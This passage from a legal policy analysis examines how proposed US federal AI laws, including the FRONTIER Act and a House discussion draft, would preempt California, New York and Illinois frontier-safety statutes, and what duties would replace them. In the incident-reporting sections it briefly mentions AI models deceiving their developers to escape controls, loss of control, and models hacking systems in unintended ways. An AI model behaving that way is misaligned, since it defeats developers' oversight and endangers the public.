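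If enacted, the White House proposals would almost certainly preempt the three state frontier laws. The White House did not define "AI development", so a state might argue that incident reports and transparency reports concern models already in use rather than their development. The duty to publish a framework would still be hard to defend, because a framework describes how the company builds and tests its models. The "undue burdens" language could cover the remaining duties, and the Utah memo suggests how the administration would apply it. The bar on penalizing developers for third parties' conduct adds little, since SB 53 penalizes a developer for its own failure to disclose.

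Preserving general consumer law would not fill the gap. A state attorney general could still sue a developer for publishing a false account of its safety testing, but a developer that published nothing would have made no false statement to sue over.

In exchange, the White House proposed no federal disclosure duties for frontier developers, such as publishing a framework or reporting incidents. The closest it came was to request that national security agencies acquire enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. For catastrophic risk, the result would closely resemble the 2025 moratorium, except that the recommendations set no end date. They do include new federal duties in one area: AI services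 that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

Even on child safety, the March recommendations may protect less state law than Trump's December instruction, in which he told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws on the subject. The recommendations preserve "generally applicable" laws that protect children, and elsewhere refer to "particular laws to protect children" as examples of general law. A child safety statute written specifically for chatbots might therefore be preempted under the March wording but not under the December wording.

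EPIC called the proposals "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Axios judged that congressional Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill with bipartisan support. The White House had a state transparency bill to consider in February but did not propose a federal version in March. Supporters of a ceiling could reply that the March proposals were only principles, and that a bill might add disclosure duties later.

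### Voluntary review and the September accord

By spring, some senior officials wanted closer federal scrutiny of the most capable models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. A White House team had spent months negotiating an order that would subject models to extended government review. Trump dropped it in May after a last-minute call from David Sacks, his AI adviser, which surprised and displeased Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

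The order Trump did sign, on June 2, made review voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the defense of government computer systems, but it also requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", whereas the state laws use computing power to define which models they cover. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

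The federal government could learn a good deal this way, because participating developers hand over the model itself, while SB 53 requires only documents. But developers can decline without penalty, and the public sees none of the results. Leading AI companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules.

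Executive Order 14409 takes no position on state law. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit, but that sentence restricts federal agencies, not states. A developer that completes the voluntary review must still meet California's requirements for a framework and incident reports. California could not accept the review in place of those reports, because it can recognize only a federal standard for reporting incidents, and the order contains none.

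On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) called voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and include a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

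The third layer resembles Illinois's audit requirement, but in Illinois the developer must publish the results in summary and redacted form, while under the accord the results go to the company's own board. Business Standard noted that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. It also does not require companies to report incidents to any government office.

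Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms less favorably, as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". None of the reported commitments concerns state law. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not specify whether Congress or the states should do so.

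The accord could still matter in state enforcement. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to check that their commitments are consistent with their state-law duties and with what they tell state attorneys general. The risk is fairly concrete under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a large developer writes the accord's audits into its framework and then skips one, California can seek a penalty, even though the accord itself is unenforceable. A federal ceiling that displaced SB 53 would remove that means of enforcement.

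## The Great American AI Act draft: a three-year bar on state rules for AI development

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to displace state rules on AI development and offered no disclosure duties in return. The next major proposal, from the House, included such duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. He persuaded Representative Lori Trahan, who had attacked the moratorium. Trahan wrote that her reason was the April announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

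On June 4 they released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with the support of two more Democrats and two more Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Many of its sections deal with education, labor statistics or cybersecurity. The dispute over state laws concerns two parts of its first title: a federal regime for frontier developers, and section 121, which would bar some state laws for three years.

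### Where the draft divides building from using

Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would forbid any state or locality to establish, keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A model, in their definition, is a set of numerical parameters that a machine-learning process has calculated from training data. Development is whatever a developer does to a model, or directs others to do, before deployment. It includes:

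- setting the goals of training or fine-tuning;
- training the model, or changing its parameters substantially in some other way;
- testing it before deployment and deciding whether it meets the applicable safety or capability thresholds.

The clause does not affect state laws of general applicability, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, or powers that the act itself gives to states. It also does not affect state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including the distribution and use of products built on a model. Deploying a model means making it available for use, copying or combination with other software.

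Suppose an AI company trains a general model, and a lender buys access to it to screen loan applicants. A state could not tell the AI company what data to train on or which tests to run before release. It could still require the lender to tell applicants that software had screened them, and it could apply its ordinary ban on discriminatory lending. If the lender fine-tuned the model on its own loan records, it would become the developer of the fine-tuned version, and a state could not write a rule specifically about that fine-tuning.

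In an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan described the federal role as "frontier model development." The clause barring state rules is wider and covers "any" model, while the draft's disclosure duties apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. A state could not require a start-up to document how it trained its hiring software, and the draft would not require it either. The same gap would exist for a new laboratory that had trained a frontier model but earned little. California's SB 53 requires such a company to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the draft would require neither.

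### Five state laws under the clause

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and preempt California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call pointed out that the draft's text does not distinguish between these two groups. The same clause would displace laws in both, but Congress would replace only the first group, the frontier laws, with similar federal duties.

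SB 53's safety framework is the clearest case of a state rule on AI development, since it describes how a company tests a model against risk thresholds, which nearly matches the draft's definition of development. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that all three frontier laws necessarily regulate development because only developers have the relevant information.

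California could still defend parts of SB 53. The law requires a transparency report when a model is released, and some of the incidents that developers must report involve models already in use, so both duties arguably concern activities "upon or after" deployment. The preemption section also defines "deploy" without the words "to a third party", which appear in the draft's general definition. California could therefore claim that a model the company uses only internally is already deployed, and that SB 53's reports on internal risks survive. A developer would answer that Congress plainly meant to replace these duties, since the draft contains federal versions of them.

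Hardly anyone disputes that the draft would preempt AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objects that the law has no size threshold and so burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier laboratories. The draft has no equivalent requirement, though it would start a pilot program for a voluntary documentation template.

There is more dispute over whether the clause would preempt other state laws. Bullock thinks it would preempt far more than the frontier laws. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply by a supporter of the clause in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". It argues that only a few companies train frontier models, while hundreds of thousands of AI systems are built on top of models every year, and most state laws regulate those systems.

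| State law | What it regulates | Bullock | Out of Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Falls | Falls |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Falls | Training-data documentation probably falls |
| Texas TRAIGA | Building AI systems for certain harmful purposes | Falls | Survives |
| Colorado SB 189 | Software that helps make important decisions about people | Falls | Mostly survives |
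| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Chatbot operators' duties, including to minors | Uncertain | Survives |

Bullock notes that the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bars anyone from building an AI system in order to generate illegal deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. His critic notes that Texas cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. That limits when Texas may sue, but the conduct being punished could still be the training of a model. Bullock's reading seems better if a company trained an image model to generate such material, while his critic's seems better if the company built a chatbot on another company's model without altering the parameters.

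Colorado's SB 189, the replacement for the algorithmic discrimination act that xAI challenged, covers the use of automated tools in consequential decisions and puts some duties on the tools' developers. The critic expects few of those developers to be model developers, but the draft's definition of a model has no minimum size. Software that scores job applicants often contains a small model trained on past data, and whoever trained it would be a developer under the draft. The draft could therefore block more of SB 189 than the critic expects, although the Colorado law's rules on how businesses use such tools should survive.

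Chatbot laws for children are the hardest case, because a state may regulate the company that offers a chatbot when the fix lies in the model's training. ARI argues that a company can comply with a ban on chatbots capable of encouraging suicide only by training the model differently. Bullock's critic replies that operators can add output filters, parental controls and procedures that send a user in crisis to human help. Idaho's law fits the critic's account well, because it requires operators to have measures such as disclosures and protocols for suicidal users, and it exempts a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

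A law requiring that a chatbot never encourage self-harm would be more vulnerable, because filters sometimes fail and retraining might then be the only remedy. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly distinguishes laws on how companies offer chatbots from laws that require changes to training. DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, expects laws on companion bots to be unaffected.

### How a court might read "specifically regulating"

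Bullock's prediction rests on how courts have read other preemption clauses. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", he writes, so no precedent settles its meaning. The phrase is narrower than "relating to" in ERISA and, in his view, broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal anti-spam statute CAN-SPAM, under which a court looks only at what a state law regulates on its face. He expects courts to ask instead whether a state law has the effect of regulating development, as they have done under federal statutes on energy efficiency, clean air, meat inspection and trucking.

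Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred California from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so the state banned the sale of meat produced in ways it disapproved of. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If it had been upheld, any state could have avoided the federal preemption clause by writing its rules as sales bans. Bullock concludes that a state law would probably be preempted if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models, even if the law was addressed to operators.

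The comparison is imperfect because, as Bullock acknowledges, the clauses in these cases were broader than the draft's. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of products that incorporate a model, and a sales ban is a law on distribution. The critic doubts that a court would call a rule about AI systems a "specific" regulation of model development merely because compliance required changes to a model.

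But a purely literal reading would defeat the clause, because New York could repeal its framework requirement and instead prohibit companies from offering any model in the state unless the developer had published a framework. *National Meat* suggests that a court would reject such an obvious evasion. Courts would most likely look at a state law's effect when it does little except direct how companies build models, and would leave most chatbot laws in place. It might take several years of litigation to make that clear, and the clause lasts only three years.

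Bullock says that if the sponsors really mean to displace only frontier safety laws, an amendment making this clear would win over much of the opposition, or at least neutralize it.

### What the states would receive in return

The draft would replace state rules on AI development with federal rules that borrow heavily from state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and all covered frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk to life, they would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that the draft would establish by statute. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

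The draft drops the states' condition that stolen weights or loss of control must hurt someone before a developer has to report the incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it also drops their separate category for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls.

The largest addition is auditing. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI, and undergo a review twice a year. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, which the draft defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Bullock regards this as much stronger than Illinois's audit, but he sees no clear penalty for a developer whose measures the auditor finds inadequate, so the developer could receive a critical report and do little about it. Trahan's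 office has signaled that it may fix this.

The draft would also shield licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had reviewed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The draft protects state common law only from its preemption section, so the auditor shield could still block victims' state claims.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports and then sue to enforce the federal duties, including in states that have no frontier law today. Trahan's office says this means that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The text only partly supports this. Attorneys general must opt in before they can sue, and they do so under regulations that Commerce and CAISI must write first. If the agencies never wrote them, states might be unable to opt in. A state suit would also pause whenever the US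 Attorney General sued over the same violations. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's suit.

The draft would also leave a gap after enactment. Preemption would begin that day, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. During that year, California could not penalize a company for abandoning its framework, and for up to six months there might be no federal office ready to take routine incident reports. The frameworks and federal suits would not depend on new rules, but the audits would, because no auditor could be licensed without them.

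All of these provisions would expire three years after enactment, including the audits, the incident reports, CAISI's statutory authority and the ban on state laws. Trahan told Hendrix that the deadline was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. She cited Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability, as a policy that Congress has never had to evaluate seriously. If Congress did not act by then, state laws still on the books could take effect again.

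### Whether only the federal government can do this

The strongest case for the draft rests on national security rather than the cost of complying with many state laws. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two. Regulating it would then be a complex technical task, and only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to do it. Agencies take years to build that competence, so Congress should start now.

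Bullock gives a recent example of what happens without it. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials appeared surprised, relied on powers Congress had designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. He doesn't say whether the decision itself was right.

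The draft would let Commerce set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply with a thin one, as he thinks xAI does in California. CAISI could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of lenient firms. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for this work, compared with CAISI's current appropriation of $15 million, according to Trahan's office.

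Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The three-year limit also weakens the argument for building capacity, which takes years, because CAISI's statutory authority would lapse just as its staff gained experience. Bullock admits that much depends on whether Commerce does the job well, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The department also missed its deadline for the list of "onerous" state AI laws. Bullock argues that the legal powers would be worth having even if this administration used them poorly, because a later crisis might create the will to use them.

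The capacity argument supports creating a federal regime, but it doesn't show that states must stop regulating while that regime develops. CAISI could license auditors while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. ARI raises this objection, saying it would welcome an incomplete federal framework but not one used to restrict the states.

### Supporters, opponents and a narrower alternative

Trahan defended the draft by telling Hendrix, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," and called preemption without a meaningful standard a moratorium. She insisted that states keep authority where AI affects people directly, in areas such as housing, hiring and health care. Obernolte presented the draft as a step toward a clear federal framework that would promote innovation and keep the United States in the lead. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial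 Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan urged Congress not to wait.

Trahan's own party was less receptive. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. The commission's co-chairs, who include Ted Lieu, Obernolte's former partner on a bipartisan AI task force, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock finds the first complaint misguided because he thinks no other federal bill introduced so far is nearly as ambitious on catastrophic risk.

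ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake". His group argues that states have held technology companies accountable while Congress stalled, and that training records are often the only evidence of why a model caused harm. The group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state before the release. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

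Hendrix lists the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, among the critics. Its president, Liz Shuler, had already warned Congress during an earlier preemption fight over the defense bill that such a law would halt state work on AI and roll back protections for workers (Shuler, November 2025). The federation also signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, arguing that federal law should be a floor because a fixed framework would soon become obsolete and leave workers exposed to new tools. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered the June draft with "Hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry.

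Hendrix names the trade associations Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council as supporters. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and the data-sharing requirements, which it said could expose trade secrets. The audits were also the main thing the states' defenders might have accepted in exchange for preemption, so weakening them to satisfy industry would have made the bargain harder to defend. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

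Despite his praise for the federal regime, Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance because of section 121. He wants Congress to preempt issue by issue, displacing state laws only on subjects that a federal act regulates. A broad bar blocks state laws that nobody has identified yet, including any that legislatures might pass between 2027 and 2029 as models become more capable. It also creates needless opposition, since parents' groups have no reason to give up child safety laws for a bill about catastrophic risk that does nothing for children. The drawback of his approach is that Congress would have to pass many such laws, and it has not yet passed any.

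For frontier safety, Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which states give up their laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports, and Congress enacts strong versions of all three. That would spare AB 2013, TRAIGA and the chatbot laws. But it would still set a ceiling for the three state frontier laws, so New York would lose its 72-hour deadline and its new office's power to write stricter rules. ARI would still object.

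## The FRONTIER Act as introduced: federal duties in place of state ones

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill that covers only frontier models. H.R. 9925 is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors.

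The sponsors dropped the draft's three-year bar on state rules for AI development. Section 9 of the new bill would instead bar states, with no end date, from regulating what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits them, and which incidents they report. Bullock had said he could accept such a limit if Congress enacted strong versions of the same rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, quotes Bullock as calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". By late 2026 the sponsors were reportedly revising it to let states exceed the federal rules, but the July text is the fullest example of federal duties that states may not exceed.

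### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides frontier developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
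| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from internal use; register its owners and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

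The state laws use a simpler test for their heavier duties, which apply above $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million would have to publish a framework under the bill but not in California. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish one in California but not under the bill. If section 9 ended the California duty, that company would not have to publish a framework under either law. King sees a similar gap at the top, where a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never count as very large.

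A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive the reports and license the IVOs. The June draft had given most of this work to CAISI.

The framework and the transparency report closely follow the state template. A framework would have to cover nine topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk, the security of its model weights and its decisions about internal use. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by rule. A developer that released a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could delay publishing its transparency report, but would have to give the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that release.

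The yearly compliance auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework. The bill borrows Illinois's rules on the auditor's access and independence. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safety measures are good enough, using the June draft's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk.

An IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven days to judge the response. Bullock had complained that under the June draft a developer could receive a critical report and do little about it. The July bill still sets no direct penalty for refusing a correction, but it penalizes a company that misrepresents its response to the Under Secretary. The Under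 Secretary's rules must also cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action". If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The bill sets much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than the draft, which allowed 15 days for routine reports, as California does. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it occurred, and must alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident includes stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It also restores a category the draft dropped, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The reports would stay confidential, and Congress and the president would receive only anonymized, aggregated information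 each year from 2028.

Each violation of these transparency and reporting duties could cost a developer up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. Publishing a framework 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. This penalty applies to every frontier developer, whereas the state penalties apply only to large ones.

Under Section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state frontier laws includes this power. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order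 in federal court in Washington. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

Federal officials, including the president, could not restrict a model on this ground in any other way. That addresses part of Bullock's complaint about June, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, though officials could still use export controls for other reasons.

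### The words of section 9

Under section 9, no state or locality may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three subject areas:

- **Transparency:** a developer's disclosures, to a state or anyone else, about its handling of catastrophic risk, its tests for that risk, or a model's capabilities and training where the disclosure relates to that risk.
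- **Auditing and verification:** any outside assessment or certification of a developer that relates to catastrophic risk, including duties to register or to hand over weights, code or data for that purpose.
- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to a government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", or about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

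This is much narrower than the June clause. California's AB 2013 should survive, because the training data summaries it requires have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) still listed AB 2013 among the laws that Trahan's office expected Congress to preempt, but the office had drawn up that list for the June draft. Most of the dispute over chatbot laws and the Texas and Colorado acts would also disappear.

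Under the clause's exceptions, states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors from AI-related harm, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

But the ban on state rules covers more companies than the federal duties do. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. The bill would not require a catastrophic-risk report on a model just below the computing threshold, and states could not require one.

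Section 9 does not mention rules about how safe a model must be. A state law that requires developers to build in a shutdown switch, or forbids the release of a model that fails a particular test, is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. On the text, a state could regulate the model itself more freely than disclosures, audits and reports about it, an odd result for a bill meant to provide one national standard. A developer challenging such a law might point to the exception for rules on AI use, which applies only if the state puts no substantive obligations on model development. But that condition limits the exception and does not create a separate ban. The developer would probably do better to argue implied conflict, meaning that the state rule obstructs the balance Congress struck in the federal act.

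### What "new" does to the state laws

The bill does not define "new", and the future of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 depends on what it means.

In the everyday sense, a new obligation is one that a state creates after Congress acts. If section 9 uses the word this way, it would leave the three statutes in place but stop states from adding to them. King's description suggests this reading, since he writes that the federal framework would take precedence over "new state laws". Section 9 also has no words comparable to those in the federal pesticide statute, which forbids states to "continue in effect" certain rules.

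The time-based reading conflicts with the sponsors' account. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations" but describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives the three laws as examples. The summary has no legal force, and some judges would ignore it, but a reading that spares all three laws is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose. The ban on enforcing state rules, as well as adopting them, also suggests that the sponsors had existing laws in mind.

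Even on this reading, a court would have to choose the date for deciding which obligations are new. If Congress had enacted the bill in mid-December 2026, California's duties would already have been in force, but New York's would have been two weeks away and Illinois's audits a year away. A developer could argue that an obligation is new if it has not yet begun, or that any rule New York's office wrote later would be new.

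"New" could also mean additional. Section 9 would then displace only state duties that go beyond the federal ones, and a state duty identical to a federal one would survive. In *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court read the federal pesticide statute this way, although it bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers alleged that Dow's weed killer Strongarm, whose label recommended it wherever peanuts are grown, had stunted their crops in alkaline soil. The lower court had held that federal law barred their claims because a verdict would push Dow to change the label.

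The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed", which includes a state's common-law duties but not a verdict that merely gives a company a reason to change its label. It also held that a state may impose a labeling duty equivalent to the federal one and add its own remedy, such as damages, for violating it. The Court sent the farmers' claims about the label itself back to the lower court to decide whether Texas law matched the federal standard.

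If courts read section 9 the same way, a state could require the federal framework word for word and let its attorney general seek state penalties when a company failed to follow it. New York would have more trouble defending its incident-reporting requirement, because federal law would require companies to report to the Under Secretary, not to a New York office. The three states could avoid the problem by using their existing provisions for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal standard, since a state duty to obey the federal standard is close to what the Court allowed in *Bates*.

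Four weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court showed in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) how closely state and federal duties must match. John Durnell had used the weed killer Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The state appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that Missouri and federal law both require adequate warnings.

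The Supreme Court reversed, 7–2, holding that this comparison was made at "far too high a level of generality". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly found that the weed killer's main ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved a label without a warning. Monsanto had to use that label until the agency approved or required another, so a state duty to add a warning was in addition to a specific federal requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in dissent that the majority "misunderstands FIFRA's requirements" and left Durnell without a remedy, as quoted in KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026).

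Lawyers emphasize different aspects of the decision's reach. National Law Review's *SCOTUS* describes it as covering at least cases in which the EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk. The law firm Dechert thinks the Court signaled that its analysis applies to other products with similar preemption clauses, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

*Durnell* would narrow what counts as a matching state duty under the FRONTIER Act. Once the Under Secretary had written minimum requirements for frameworks, a state could not defend different requirements by arguing that both governments want adequate frameworks. But no federal official would approve a developer's framework in advance, the way the EPA approves a label, and the bill would not stop a company from publishing more than the minimum. The closest parallel to *Durnell* would be a dispute over redactions. If the Under Secretary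 ruled that a company had properly redacted a passage in its IVO report, a state order to publish that passage would conflict with a specific federal decision.

The third possibility is that an obligation is new whenever the state creates it, rather than applying a general duty such as the duty not to deceive consumers. This reading fits the sponsors' aim and would displace even a state law that exactly copied the federal rules. But "new" would then add almost nothing to the clause.

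The table applies each meaning to four state measures, two of them hypothetical.

| State measure | "New" means later than the federal act | "New" means beyond the federal duties | "New" means created by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's published framework | Survives | Survives where it matches the federal framework | Falls |
| New York's 72-hour report to a state office | Survives, if the court treats the duty as older than the act | Probably falls | Falls |
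| A 2028 law setting a 48-hour deadline | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A 2028 law adding state penalties for breaking the federal duties | Uncertain | Survives | Probably falls |

In *Bates*, the Court said it had a duty to accept a plausible reading that disfavors preemption, which would once have helped the states with an ambiguity like this. The states can rely on *Bates* less now, because the Court suggested in 2016 that the presumption against preemption does not apply to express preemption clauses. A court would probably find that section 9 displaces at least the parts of the three laws that exceed the federal act, but the sponsors could settle the question by replacing "new" with a more precise phrase.

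### What attorneys general could still do

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risk, audit reports and IVO findings. They could then sue under the federal act for the same penalties of up to $1 million a day and for court orders requiring compliance. This power would be new to the 47 states without a frontier law. But only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

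The terms for state lawsuits are nearly the same as in June. A state's case still pauses if the US Attorney General later sues over the same violations. A state must normally notify federal officials before it files, and the US Attorney General may intervene and appeal. If a federal suit is already pending, a state cannot sue the same company over the same violations. For disclosure violations, the provision containing this rule mistakenly cites the paragraph that authorizes state suits instead of the one that authorizes federal suits. Section 5, on IVOs, contains the same rule with the correct reference, so a court would probably disregard the mistake.

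The opt-in process for attorneys general is a bigger problem for the states. Attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline, whereas the rules on frameworks and IVO licenses are due within 180 days. A state could argue that the regulations govern only the form of the opt-in, so it can join without them. If a court disagreed, the Under Secretary's failure to write the regulations could leave every state without reports and unable to sue under the act or enforce its own frontier law.

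General state law would still apply to developers, including in suits over false safety claims and in victims' negligence suits. *Bates* and *Durnell* both treated common-law duties as state requirements, but the pesticide clause in those cases, unlike section 9, has no exception for general laws.

### Immunity for the IVOs

Victims would have much less recourse against an IVO. Section 5 keeps the June draft's shield for these licensed auditors, which blocks state and federal claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exceptions in section 9 do not limit this shield, so a reader who checked only the part of the bill labeled as covering state law would miss a significant displacement of state tort law.

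Suppose an IVO negligently approves a model's safety measures, and an attacker later uses the model to shut down a hospital network, killing patients and causing $2 billion in damage. The hospitals could not recover their financial losses from the IVO. The patients' families could sue it only in federal court, and only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The families could not obtain the IVO's documents until it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The IVO could not be liable if it had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal statute that shields companies making drugs and vaccines for public health emergencies.

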